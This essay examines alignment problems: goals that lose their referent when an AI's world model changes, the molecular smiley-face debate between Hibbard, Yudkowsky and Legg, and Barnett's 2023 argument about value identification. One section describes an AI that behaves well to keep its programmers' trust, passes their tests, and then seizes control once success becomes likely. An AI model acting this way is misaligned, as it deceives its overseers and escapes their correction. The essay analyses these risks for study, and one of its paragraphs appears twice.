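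The restriction may not achieve much, because a language that can express almost anything can also express a simulator for some other program. If the environment has no natural description in the readable language, the simplest hypothesis may be a readable simulator that runs an unreadable model. The diamonds would then be represented inside the unreadable model and hard to identify, much as they were for AIXI-atomic. Even if the language works as intended, the agent still has to know which category is the right one.

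One way for an agent to find carbon in its world model is to search for something that fits a description. Arbital's description is, roughly, a thing made of six smaller things of one type, near six of a second type and six of a third, which shares things of the first type with four neighbours like itself in a tetrahedral arrangement. The description doesn't use the words "electron", "proton" or "neutron", so it could match a model with unfamiliar labels. The agent can run the same search again if its representation changes.

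Whoever writes such a description has to guess how the new model will represent carbon. Programmers who had never heard of protons could say only that each atom is bound to four similar ones, so a search using their description could also accept silicon. A more detailed description depends on knowledge of physics that the programmers may not have. About one carbon atom in ninety in an ordinary diamond has seven neutrons, so a search that required exactly six protons, six neutrons and six electrons would reject part of every stone.

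Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* uses description-matching in the design of an agent. The agent spends a training period learning a model of its environment, then switches to a utility function that it calculates from the model. To make this calculation possible, software matches specifications to structures in the model. A specification could be almost anything, including text, images or sounds. If the goal is to keep a man called John Smith healthy, the specification might include his name, address and photograph.

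Hibbard's main purpose was to stop agents from deceiving themselves. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described a "delusion box" that lets an agent overwrite its observations, and argued that many kinds of agent would use it to give themselves perfect scores. Hibbard compares his design to how he thinks about his dogs. He cares whether they are happy, judges this from his mental picture of them resting in the kitchen, and would avoid any delusion that made the picture less accurate.

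In his first example, the environment contains three yes-or-no variables, and the agent can see two of them. It earns a point whenever one of its outputs matches the variable it can't see. The two visible variables repeat a cycle of seven steps. Two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, so the agent infers that there must be a third, which matches the specification "the variable I don't observe". The agent then has a reason not to use the delusion box, because blocking its view would make its guesses about the hidden variable worse. In a second example, an agent that keeps observing the environment scores an average of 0.875 per step, while one that uses the box scores 0.5.

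These examples support the claim about self-deception, at least for simple environments that the agent can't predict perfectly. They provide less evidence about ontological crises. Hibbard assumes that the matching software exists, and the match is unambiguous in the examples because he designed the environment that way. He acknowledges that there might be no unobserved variable, or more than one. If a better model split the hidden variable in two, the agent would face the same sort of choice as with the middle square. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) combined the model-based design with his earlier view that machines should learn human values statistically. Statistical learning would replace a written specification of what people value, but the agent would still have to find the people in its model.

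### Pointing at the cause

Programmers who can't describe diamond adequately could instead show the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever causes the pictures labelled "diamond". This requires a model that represents causes, but nobody has to know what diamond consists of.

A label has many causes. In Yudkowsky's strawberry example, they run from the farm that grew the fruit to the person who presses the button. Concepts later in that chain fit the labels better because they reflect both the fruit and every mistake made along the way. Experiments would make this problem worse, since pressing the button with nothing on the pedestal still produces a positive label.

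Engineers could forbid any concept that involves the person or the button. Yudkowsky worries that a powerful learner would then find some extremely complicated property of the object on the pedestal that amounted to a hidden model of how people react to it. He doesn't regard the problem as hopeless, and suggests limiting how complicated the strawberry concept may become once the agent has learned it well. Such a limit seems most promising for a concept that really is simple, as diamond appears to be.

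Arbital also describes a stranger failure, which it attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano. A distant superintelligence could decide to run many simulations of agents that cannot tell themselves apart from ours. If our agent could predict this decision, it might conclude that its pictures most probably came from the simulator, which could make their cause anything it liked. This failure requires an agent that reasons about distant superintelligences and takes its conclusions literally, so it is a remote concern for a machine that learns from webcam pictures.

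### Water and jade

Philosophers of language have a similar disagreement about how words get their referents. Descriptivists hold that a word refers to whatever fits a description speakers associate with it. As Raatikainen notes in *Indeterminacy and reference*, this was the dominant view until the early 1970s, when Saul Kripke, Keith Donnellan, Hilary Putnam and others attacked it. Their alternative gives causal history a larger role. Somebody names a sample, and the word then refers to anything of the same kind.

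Putnam's best-known argument concerns Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of either liquid, an Earth dweller and a counterpart on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about "water". Their shared description would have fitted both liquids. Putnam held that the Earth dweller nevertheless referred to H2O and the counterpart to XYZ, because those were the liquids around them.

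If Putnam is right, a word can keep its referent through a revolution in physics or chemistry, which is what the diamond engineers want. They could point to some diamonds and tell the agent to make more of the same stuff, whatever it turns out to be. But the agent would need to know what counts as the same. If "the same" means the same element, graphite qualifies. Requiring the same arrangement of atoms as well would rule out graphite but not synthetic diamond, which is a problem for anyone who wants natural stones.

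The causal theory also has a version of the strawberry problem. Devitt (1998) writes in *Historical–causal theories* that its supporters have to explain which sort of causal chain fixes a name's referent, and what happens when confusion or error enters the chain. Devitt's own answer is that speakers connect a name to its bearer through repeated encounters, not only when they first use the name. More labelled examples would help an agent in the same way if the mistakes were rare and random, but not if the button concept fitted every example, including the mistakes.

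The history of jade shows that people don't always follow the rule Putnam's argument suggests. The word covers two minerals with quite different chemistry, nephrite and jadeite. Putnam thought Chinese speakers had always applied their word to both. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte disputes this, as Neil Levy explains in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, a review of LaPorte's book of the same name. On LaPorte's account, Chinese craftsmen worked with nephrite for thousands of years before they encountered jadeite. They recognized at once that it was a different mineral, which put them in the position of a visitor to Twin Earth, but after some debate they decided to call it jade too.

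Longy's *Do we need two notions of natural kind* dates the change to the 1860s. Until then, "jade" had functioned like the name of a single natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anybody classifies it. According to another review of LaPorte's book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, experts decided that jade was two natural kinds, but nobody encouraged the public to change how it used the word.

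"Topaz" originally meant a yellow stone, and people extended it to blue stones with basically the same microstructure. They kept "ruby" for red stones, even though stones of other colours have the same microstructure. LaPorte concludes that such words are vague until a discovery forces a decision, and that more than one decision would be correct. The facts still rule out many decisions, so biologists could have decided that whales were fish but not that they were rodents.

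Levy finds the jade case underdeveloped, because Chinese speakers do sometimes distinguish the two minerals, and calling both of them jade may mean no more than calling koalas bears. This is a fair objection to using jade to refute Putnam. It matters less for designing an agent, which has to either make jadeite or not. The histories of topaz and ruby suggest that knowing the microstructure wouldn't settle whether it should.

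### Asking the programmers

Ordinary speakers leave many such decisions to other people. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still talk about elms because someone in his community could tell them apart. An agent might rely on its programmers in a similar way. Arbital recommends that an agent with several possible matches for its goal ask its programmers about them, especially if the matches call for different plans, rather than pursue a weighted mixture. De Blanc's treatment of the middle square produces such a mixture.

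To ask its programmers, the agent has to know who they are. If it defines a programmer in terms of carbon atoms, it may find none in a quantum world. If it defines a programmer as whoever types at a certain console, it can satisfy the definition by taking over the console. Arbital suggests identifying the programmers as the agents that caused the AI's code to exist, but the agent still has to match that description to its new model.

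Programmers could also inspect the model after every change and reconnect the goal by hand. According to Arbital, this is workable if they can read the changes fast enough, or if most changes leave certain levels of the model intact. Arbital therefore describes the whole problem as one of those that engineers are more likely to avoid in practice.

A commenter on Arbital's page doubted that "programmer" would need special repair. The agent's beliefs about programmers would probably adjust to the new physics, and would even influence which physics it accepted, since an agent that has dealt with programmers every day has good evidence against any theory that implies they don't exist. But if the agent's goal still used the old definition, it could know exactly who its programmers are and still have no reason to ask them anything.

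## Molecular smiley faces: how a category can fit every example and still be wrong

An agent that asks its programmers what they mean still needs answers it can use, and people are much better at recognizing happiness than at defining it. Hibbard based his 2001 proposal on people's ability to recognize happiness. He had considered governing intelligent machines with laws, like Isaac Asimov's three 1942 laws for fictional robots, but he thought laws were inevitably ambiguous and worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He wanted to give machines motives instead.

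The design relies on reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and does more of whatever brings rewards. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that ability permanently into more complex machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalized when people were unhappy. The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and those predictions would serve as further rewards.

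Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number. A machine that maximized average happiness, for example, might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it.

The molecular smiley faces are something of a caricature, because they have no voices, body language or future health to predict. But a tiny mannequin that laughed and waved would have a voice and body language, and an ingenious machine could keep adding features. Each extra signal rules out many wrong categories, but others may still fit.

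### Two ways to sort the same examples

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with two small sets of pictures. The AI trains on the first set, which a person has labeled. It sees the second, unlabeled set only after it has become superintelligent. By then the world contains new things, such as nanofactories, which build objects molecule by molecule. The table compares two categories the AI might have learned.

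| Pictures | Label | "Human smiles" | "Smiling shapes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human smiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car | No | No | No |
| A new human smile | None | Yes | Yes |
| Two new frowns, two new cats, two galaxies and two nanofactories | None | No | No |
| Two molecular smiley faces | None | No | Yes |

Both categories fit every label, and they disagree about only two of the eleven new pictures. The labels on the first set don't rule out any of the 2^11, or 2,048, ways to sort the new pictures into "yes" and "no".

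The same reasoning applies to all possible images. If an image has only three pixels, each black or white, there are eight possible images. A category either includes or excludes each one, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible categories. Each labelled image halves the number of categories that still fit. After five labels, eight categories remain, and each of the three unlabelled images belongs to four of them. A learner that gave all eight categories equal weight would have learned nothing about those three images.

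A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits, and 2^(2^65,536) possible categories of images. A million labelled photographs would halve the number of categories that fit a million times, which would make no noticeable difference. A learner with no preference among the categories would have to see every possible image before it could be sure of the right one.

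The examples may also lack some of the information needed to draw the boundary. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose feeding tube doctors removed in 2005 after years of litigation. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece wouldn't help an AI decide whether ending her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece could have survived in her condition, so whoever labelled the pictures would never have had to classify someone like her.

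The boundary can also depend on what people want the category for. Someone sorting paintings would probably say the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. In Yudkowsky's view, Hibbard found it obvious that a molecular face isn't a smile because he already knew what he wanted a superintelligence to do.

People disagreed bitterly about the Schiavo case, so an AI could study everything they said and still not find an agreed answer. But hardly anyone would want a galaxy full of molecular faces. An AI couldn't learn this from a set of smile photographs alone, but it could easily infer it from a wider record of what people care about.

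### What decides between the categories

The count proves that labels alone can't determine a category. We can't predict from the count which category a given learner will pick, because that depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the same data.

Suppose that in the three-pixel example, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the images 100 and 111 are labelled "yes" and 000, 001 and 010 are labelled "no". A learner that favours rules about a single pixel will conclude that the first pixel must be black, so it will label 101 and 110 "yes". Another learner might favour rules about matching pixels and conclude that the first must be black and the other two the same, so it will label both images "no". Both rules fit all five of the original labelled images.

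Yudkowsky didn't deny that learning works. He wrote that supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias, and he worried that the learner's bias might not match what its user had in mind. The large number of possible classifications is weak evidence for such a mismatch. In the same essay, he ridiculed the idea of training a neural network to play chess from winning and losing sequences of moves. Sixteen years later, a commenter pointed out that ChessGPT, a network trained on records of games, does play chess. There are also astronomically many ways to classify sequences of chess moves, so a large number of possibilities isn't by itself a reason to expect failure.

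Another commenter proposed choosing the simplest category that fits the examples. The rule is sensible, and induction needs something like it. But someone replied that it isn't obvious whether "tank" is simpler than "cloudy day", and that an anti-tank unit and a solar power company would want different answers anyway. Simplicity might even favour the molecular faces, since "smiling shape" is a simpler category than "smiling shape that belongs to a person".

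The tanks and clouds in that reply come from one of the most popular stories about neural networks. In Yudkowsky's version, which he warned might not be true, the US Army wanted a network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained a network on half of them and tested it on the rest. It classified every test photograph correctly, but when the Pentagon tried it on new pictures, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Their test didn't reveal this because the test photographs had the same flaw.

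The writer Gwern Branwen spent years looking for the source of the tank story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions and concludes that the incident probably never happened. The researchers worked in the 1960s, the 1980s or during the Gulf War, and the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood. The network relied on clouds, shadows or an accident in developing the film. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told the story in 1992 and called it a legend, but Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he repeated it in a book the same year. In their version, the photos with tanks were the sunny ones.

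Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on a real project to recognize tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Kanal later recalled that it went well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A preliminary study shows that they were already processing their images to remove differences in overall brightness.

The part about the weather may have come from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he told Yudkowsky that he had attended a talk about a tank-detecting network some fifty years earlier, and had suggested there that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks that the talk described Kanal and Randall's work, and that as people repeated Fredkin's suggestion, they gradually came to present it as an actual finding. This is a good guess, though there is no direct evidence that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's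 project.

Milder failures of this kind happen. One image classifier learned to identify horses by the copyright watermarks on their photographs. In another case that Branwen cites, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros found in 2011 that a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% on the image collection it was trained on to 36% on another. The drop was substantial, but the classifier had clearly learned something about cars.

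Branwen also argues that a modern image network would be unlikely to make the exact mistake in the story. Convolutional networks, a common type, tend to rely on edges and local shapes rather than average brightness. Engineers also often train them on brightened and darkened copies of each photograph, which makes brightness a poor clue. Trained on the same 100 labelled photographs, such a network would be much more likely to learn to detect tanks.

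The engineers can supply that bias because they know that brightness doesn't matter. They would have an equally good reason to make a smile detector ignore size, since a face fills more of the picture when the person stands closer to the camera. But a detector that ignored size might well accept an image of a molecular face. Choosing a good bias for unfamiliar cases requires some idea of what those cases will be.

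A designer could add a third answer, "unlike anything in training", and have the machine refer those cases to a person. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested this but noted that it works only if the machine can represent the difference that matters. A colour-blind machine trained on black dots won't flag an orange one as unusual.

### Telling things apart and classifying them

In his public reply of 2006, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself. In the smiley-face scenario, the AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. Hibbard pointed out that even simple neural networks could learn to tell the two apart.

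Answering Hibbard on 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. So could a trivial program, because two different images are two different strings of ones and zeros. But being able to distinguish images doesn't determine how to classify them, since an image doesn't contain a tag for its category. Yudkowsky illustrated this by reversing the tank story. In his version, the researchers wanted a weather detector, but a slightly different learning algorithm, given the same photographs and labels, learned to detect tanks. They would have complained that the network was too stupid to tell a sunny day from a cloudy one, meaning only that it hadn't learned what they wanted.

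Hibbard's own 2001 design makes the supposed contradiction possible, because its complex machines treat what the simple ones learned as fixed. A brilliant planner could therefore end up working to satisfy a crude classifier, which would be careless engineering but not a contradiction. Hibbard's stronger argument was that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer that outperforms any human. That leaves open whether such a recognizer would draw the boundary where people would want it in cases nobody has labelled.

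Shane Legg, an AI researcher who would co-found DeepMind two years later, responded to the argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Legg agreed that smiling faces were a bad goal, and that a machine with that goal might fill the world with them. But he thought intelligence required the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine wouldn't produce the faces by mistaking them for happy people.

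Yudkowsky replied that the issue was how an AI would classify things, not whether it could tell them apart. He gave the example of a person smiling after a burn has destroyed half of their face. A superintelligence would know that this was unusual, but it couldn't work out from that whether to count the smile. There is also no single correct abstraction for each thing. An apple, for example, is a red object, a product of evolution and an economic resource.

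Legg admitted that he wasn't sure about the burned face either. He blamed the tank failure on a small, biased set of photographs. He expected a superintelligence to avoid such mistakes by learning from vast amounts of information drawn from many sources, which would give it good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness. He suspected that engineers could fairly easily open up its "brain", find those models and make them its goals.

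Yudkowsky then distinguished categories that help a machine predict events from categories that matter only to someone with particular values. "Poison" has a complicated boundary that doesn't follow any simple chemical property, but a machine can discover it by studying what kills people. "Right" is harder, he argued, because a machine built to predict people only needs to know what they will call right. Cocaine and clever but flawed arguments can both get people to say yes, and the machine doesn't need to separate those influences from the ones people would endorse if they were better informed to make its predictions.

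Legg answered that people constantly discuss their morals, in soap operas, politics and phone calls with friends, and that much of their behaviour can't be explained without those morals. He argued that a machine surrounded by people would therefore learn current human morality. He had also said that the machine wouldn't necessarily adopt that morality as its goal.

Legg answered that people constantly discuss their morals, in soap operas, politics and phone calls with friends, and that much of their behaviour can't be explained without those morals. He concluded that a machine surrounded by people would learn human morality as it currently stands. He had also said that the machine wouldn't necessarily adopt that morality as its goal.

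Legg has the stronger argument about smiles. People's reactions to molecular faces are easy to predict, so a machine that modelled people well would have a concept that excluded the faces. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger for ideals that nobody has worked out yet, since there is no behaviour to learn them from. But Legg's plan also requires engineers to find the right concept and attach the goal to it. A machine could have an excellent concept of happiness in its world model while its goal still used the old classifier.

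### A perfect concept of a smile

In the wired-faces example, the second stage of Yudkowsky's argument, categories are no longer in dispute. The machine already has a perfect concept of a smile, and it maximizes the number of smiles.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a machine could behave well for years. Suppose that it can cheer people up and get 1,000 smiles for certain, or try to seize control and manufacture a trillion. If the attempt fails, it gets none. Let p be the probability of success:

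Expected smiles from cheering people up = 1,000

Expected smiles from seizing control = p × 10^12

As long as p is below one in a billion, cheering people up is the better choice, so the machine's designers would see only pleasant behaviour. Once p rises above that, the machine changes its behaviour, although its goal and its concept of a smile are the same as before.

This explanation doesn't require deceit, but a commenter on the essay argued that deceit would soon become the main reason for the machine's good behaviour. If the machine values every smile equally, the few it can get by pleasing its programmers are trivial compared with what it could manufacture later. So once it understood its situation, it would behave well chiefly to keep their trust, and might even tell them that it had grasped the true purpose of the smiles. If a machine merely lacks the means to misbehave, engineers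 might learn something by giving it more options in a controlled setting, but a deceptive machine that recognized the test could go on behaving well.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that more smiles are always better. If the machine's utility stopped rising at 1,000 smiles, seizing control would have an expected utility of at most 1,000 × p, which can't exceed what the machine already gets from cheering people up. A cap therefore removes the enormous utility that makes a tiny chance of success worth taking, but it isn't a complete solution. The enchanted broom's utility was capped too, and the broom still flooded the workshop to make success more certain.

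Hibbard also had conditions in mind that would change the calculation. In June 2006 he asked Yudkowsky to criticize a machine that combined people's happiness so that it had no reason to increase or decrease their number, for instance by averaging. It would treat the dead as maximally unhappy and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky dismissed these details as deck chairs on the Titanic. That was unfair to at least one of them, because copying smiling faces achieves nothing under an average. Wiring real people's faces to smile would still raise the average if the machine judged happiness by expressions. To address that, Hibbard wanted the machine to model what produces long-term happiness in each person.

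Hibbard had already given a version of this answer in 2003, when he argued that the essence of intelligence is a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of behaviour. Such a model would associate happiness with a loving family, food, shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. Besides the baby who comes to love its mother, he gave the example of his wife's voice. He valued the sound of happiness in it, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

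A good model could have the opposite effect, though. The machine would learn from it that families and friends usually make people smile, and that wires do so more reliably. Hibbard's argument works if the machine comes to value the causes of the smiles for their own sake. If it still values only the smiles, a better model gives it more ways to produce them.

Humans provide evidence for both possibilities. Hibbard really cared about his wife. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that people also put up posters of smiling faces, drink diet cola, download pornography and watch *Friends*, knowing that the characters aren't their friends. Another commenter noted that evolution has built many mechanisms into human development, and that these don't always produce the usual values. Anyone hoping to repeat the process in a machine would have to understand those mechanisms and make them more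 reliable.

The wired faces also depend on the machine pursuing smiles. In reinforcement learning, a smile used as a reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. A machine that earned its rewards by being kind might come to pursue smiles, kindness, or something else that went along with both. The thought experiment can't show which of these would happen, because it starts with a machine that already pursues smiles, but experiments on systems trained on human approval can help show it.

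### Letting people correct the definition

Hibbard had abandoned the permanently fixed classifier before the 2006 exchange. The revision he published in 2004, and quoted in his first message, has two sets of learning processes. One set learns to recognize people and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognizes. The other learns how to act, and its reward is human happiness as the first set currently defines it. Hibbard thought this would be safer in a changing world because, for instance, the machine could still recognize people who had taken on new physical forms.

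Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions. In his 12 June message to Hibbard, he replaced the molecular faces with molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" In *Magical Categories*, the machine would instead mass-produce things that, by its own standards, resembled programmers declaring that hydrogen atoms were happy. It could then make happiness in any quantity, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

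The scenario is absurd, but the circularity is real. The machine's definition of a person determines whose agreement counts, and their agreement then shapes the definition. If the machine once mistook some talking devices for people, those devices could vote to expand the definition to cover more devices.

Whether the machine would arrange this on purpose depends on which definition of happiness it uses to judge plans, which Hibbard's description leaves open. If it uses its present definition, a future full of hydrogen atoms contains no happy people, so the machine has no reason to bring it about. If it instead expects a reward under whatever definition it will have later, it gains by making that definition easier to satisfy.

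In his last message in the exchange, on 15 June, Hibbard defended the revision by appealing to consensus. He argued that people constantly rely on agreeing about how to classify things, and that they agree well enough to know what others mean. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do, at least where they agree with one another. Almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being. Hibbard conceded that some cases would be ambiguous and that no machine could match everybody's judgement.

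This is his best answer to the problem of the two datasets, because it gives the machine a source of new labels. If the machine made a few molecular faces and people objected, the definition would change. Better still, the machine could describe its plans and ask people before making anything.

Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard's first message, on 6 June, had explained why he expected no such correction. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular faces, so nobody tells it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, it is superintelligent, and a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs people's frowns. His argument depends on the machine passing from harmless to unstoppable before anyone can object. If its abilities grew slowly enough for people to see the first few faces and respond, Hibbard's revision could work as he intended.

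## The case that these failures belong only to hand-written goals

Hibbard's revised design lets people keep correcting the machine, so its definition of happiness doesn't have to be right at the start. Some critics of the thought experiments go further, arguing that the diamond and smiley-face machines fail because somebody fixed a definition and attached a powerful planner to it. They think a machine that learned its goals the way it learned everything else, and kept learning, would have no fixed definition to go wrong.

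### An artefact of the diamond example

The commenter on Arbital's page who called the problem an artefact argued that whatever process taught the agent what a programmer is can teach it again when its model of physics changes. According to the commenter, the serious proposals of the time all started from what the agent perceives, and none required it to pick out its programmers from a list of basic objects. Even a formal account of language learning has to start from perception, because the learner begins without knowing either the language or the world. If nobody defined "programmer" by hand in terms of one ontology, no such definition needs repair when the ontology changes.

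Six months later, the commenter still thought the objection was serious, and reported that Nick Bostrom seemed to have arrived at it independently. When pressed, people at MIRI had instead given a subtler justification for working on the problem, one the commenter had never seen in print. The commenter accepted that it is hard to get an agent to care about things in the outside world, but thought diamonds were a strange way to describe the difficulty.

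A related complaint was that any method good enough to infer what people want would have to handle changes of ontology anyway, so research on a special solution for diamonds might be worth little. One researcher working on such solutions replied that they could still help with machines built for concrete physical tasks, but later leaned towards approaches that avoid the problem.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argued that the problem arises whenever designers want a particular result from a machine that can revise its own picture of the world without them, however engineers build it. Programmers had so far avoided the problem by keeping control of the system's structure. Pärnpuu compared the machine to a devout Christian who helps the poor because of the Bible and then loses her faith. She may go on helping them, but she needs a new reason. People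 usually have several reasons to begin with. Someone who disapproves of stealing because she has been a victim of it, values honesty and fears punishment will probably still disapprove after losing one of those reasons.

The stealing example helps the critics at least as much as it helps Pärnpuu, since it suggests that a goal with several supports can survive losing one. The argument for generality is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on the assumption that a network trained by reinforcement learning is an agent that maximizes its reward, which isn't necessarily true.

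A better reply is that the learning process may not teach the same thing the second time. Researchers studying how to get a model to report what it knows built an example from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they have learned to recognize objects from these counts, such as one that moves diagonally. An AI has discovered the cells and their rules. The people train it to answer questions about their objects by marking its answers right or wrong.

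The AI could translate each question by finding the pattern of cells that makes up the object and checking whether it is there. Or it could work out what the people would see and report what they would conclude. Both methods score perfectly as long as appearances don't mislead anyone. But the translation has to specify every cell in the pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the object, while a description of how people reason about the object grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a learner that favors short rules will report what people would conclude, even if the people never made a mistake in marking the answers. Favoring fast rules may not help, because checking every cell also takes time.

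Nobody wrote a definition in this example, yet the AI can still end up with the wrong concept. It fails differently from the diamond agent, whose goal matched nothing in its new model. This AI has two good matches and may settle on the wrong one. So the critics are probably right that a system that keeps learning won't lose its goal's referent the way AIXI-atomic did, but its goal could still come to refer to something else.

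### What Barnett argued

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett made a similar case about human values. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant, not just what they typed. Barnett thought this should persuade MIRI's researchers that alignment was somewhat easier than they had believed.

Barnett's argument depends on the difference between a machine understanding what people value, telling them on request which outcomes are good, and caring about bringing those outcomes about. Understanding alone is of limited use to engineers, because a machine that understands can lie or say nothing. They need a function that takes an outcome and returns its value in a form they can inspect. Barnett called finding such a function the value identification problem, and thought GPT-4 was well on the way to an adequate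 solution, one about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He expected that engineers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function.

In the burning building example, a model could read one description of the mother flying through the air and another of a firefighter carrying her out, and identify which outcome her son wants. The Outcome Pump had only a photograph of the mother and her distance from the building.

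Barnett complained that MIRI had treated two tasks as hard, specifying the goal and getting a machine to pursue it, and that the first was turning out to be easier than expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes or that value identification was completely solved. He also rejected the popular charge that MIRI had expected AI to lack any understanding of human values.

In the older picture, programmers build a machine out of parts that know nothing about people, and they have to set its goal before it learns. By the time it understands what they meant, it is too powerful to correct. Barnett suspected that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only shortly before they surpassed people overall. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such good language abilities so early.

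Engineers can now begin with a network that already has the relevant concepts. A reward model, for example, can start as a copy of a language model, so it has access to whatever that model learned about happiness from books and conversations. Hibbard's simple machines would have had only people's faces, voices and body language to learn from.

### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied that understanding had never been the obstacle. In 2013 Bensinger had written an essay around the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. It concerns a "seed" AI, a fairly simple program that improves itself until it is superintelligent. The programmers write its utility function at the start, when they understand human values poorly. The finished machine may understand those values perfectly and still act on the original function. The programmers can't solve this by telling the seed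 to adopt better values once it is wise enough, because they would have to write that instruction in code too, and nothing in the code would interpret "better" the way they mean it.

Barnett found some support for his own view in Bensinger's essay. The genie in it is devoted to the function its programmers gave it and indifferent only to what they intended. So the essay describes a badly specified goal, and Barnett thought language models had made it easier to specify goals well.

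Yudkowsky answered that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions. He said he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a person would approve of. Complexity matters, he argued, because engineers have only unreliable methods for shaping preferences, and an intricate goal gives those methods more chances to go wrong than a simple one.

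A language model may make the goal much less intricate, though. One participant in the discussion suggested measuring how complex a goal is given everything the machine already knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing out a person's values from scratch would take a billion bits, and that a trained network contains about a million concepts, one of which is the right one. Picking one item from a list of N takes log₂ N bits:

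log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20

On these figures, engineers would need to get only 20 bits right. They might write a short program that queries the language model about what is good.

MIRI's side replied that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves much. Several people found this comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower and less intelligent than a superintelligence and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and share its world model. They had a point, but the argument from description length has another weakness. If "what people value" takes 20 bits to pick out, "what people approve of" takes about 20 as well, so a short description makes rival concepts easier to select along with the right one.

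Other critics questioned the distinction between predicting a decent answer and choosing one. They asked how anyone knows that a model is only predicting when it refuses to help with a crime. One response was that a language model can only output probabilities for the next piece of text, and programmers decide what to do with them. But the person who gave this response did not think it explained why a network favours one answer over another. Having only one kind of output also doesn't rule out choice, since human beings can only move muscles. Barnett's opponents need evidence for their claim, as does anyone who infers good motives from good answers.

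Another participant was willing to grant that current models care about people's preferences, but said the difficulty was always making a powerful AI care robustly. Such an AI would care about nothing else, generalize correctly, and have goals that hold up under much more optimization. The participant would have become more hopeful if developers had built models that nobody could trick into misbehaving, even without separate filters.

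Earlier in 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope had objected to a comparison with evolution that was one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for pessimism about caring. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they ended up wanting ice cream and contraceptives. Pope replied that people come to want ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. Evolution could not withhold that reward during a person's lifetime, but engineers choose which behaviour to reward throughout a network's training. He thought training was more like a person's upbringing than like the evolution of the species.

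This is a good criticism of the analogy. Engineers have far more control over a network's experience than evolution had over anyone's childhood. They can also read and change every number in the network, but they are much worse at interpreting those numbers. An engineer who rewards only good behaviour may strengthen a concern for people, a concern for approval, or some mixture nobody has a name for.

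### Is value more like diamond or like noise?

Soares had trouble seeing why GPT-4's ethical answers should matter if Barnett agreed that understanding was never the hard part. After a few attempts, he restated Barnett's argument in a way that Barnett accepted. In this version, Soares had supposedly once expected that engineers would need a lot of work to get good moral judgements out of human data, but they managed it with very little. So human value must be more like "diamond", a compact concept that a learner finds easily, and less like "a bunch of random noise". That would make alignment easier, at least the part about choosing what to aim for, which Soares put at under a fifth of the problem.

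GPT-4's success is evidence that moral judgements are not random. If they were, a learner would need a label for every case, as with the black-and-white images whose categories had no pattern. A model that answers new dilemmas sensibly must have found a pattern. But a concept like Yudkowsky's "poison", which is messy but learnable, lies between random categories and concepts like diamond. GPT-4's success fits a concept like "poison" at least as well as one like diamond.

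Soares's main reply was that the hard part is to single out a concept that remains good when a superintelligence pursues it as far as possible, not to know that you should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Barnett answered that GPT-4 grasped far subtler points than the ambulance example, and that if ordinary people could single out such concepts, GPT-4 nearly could too.

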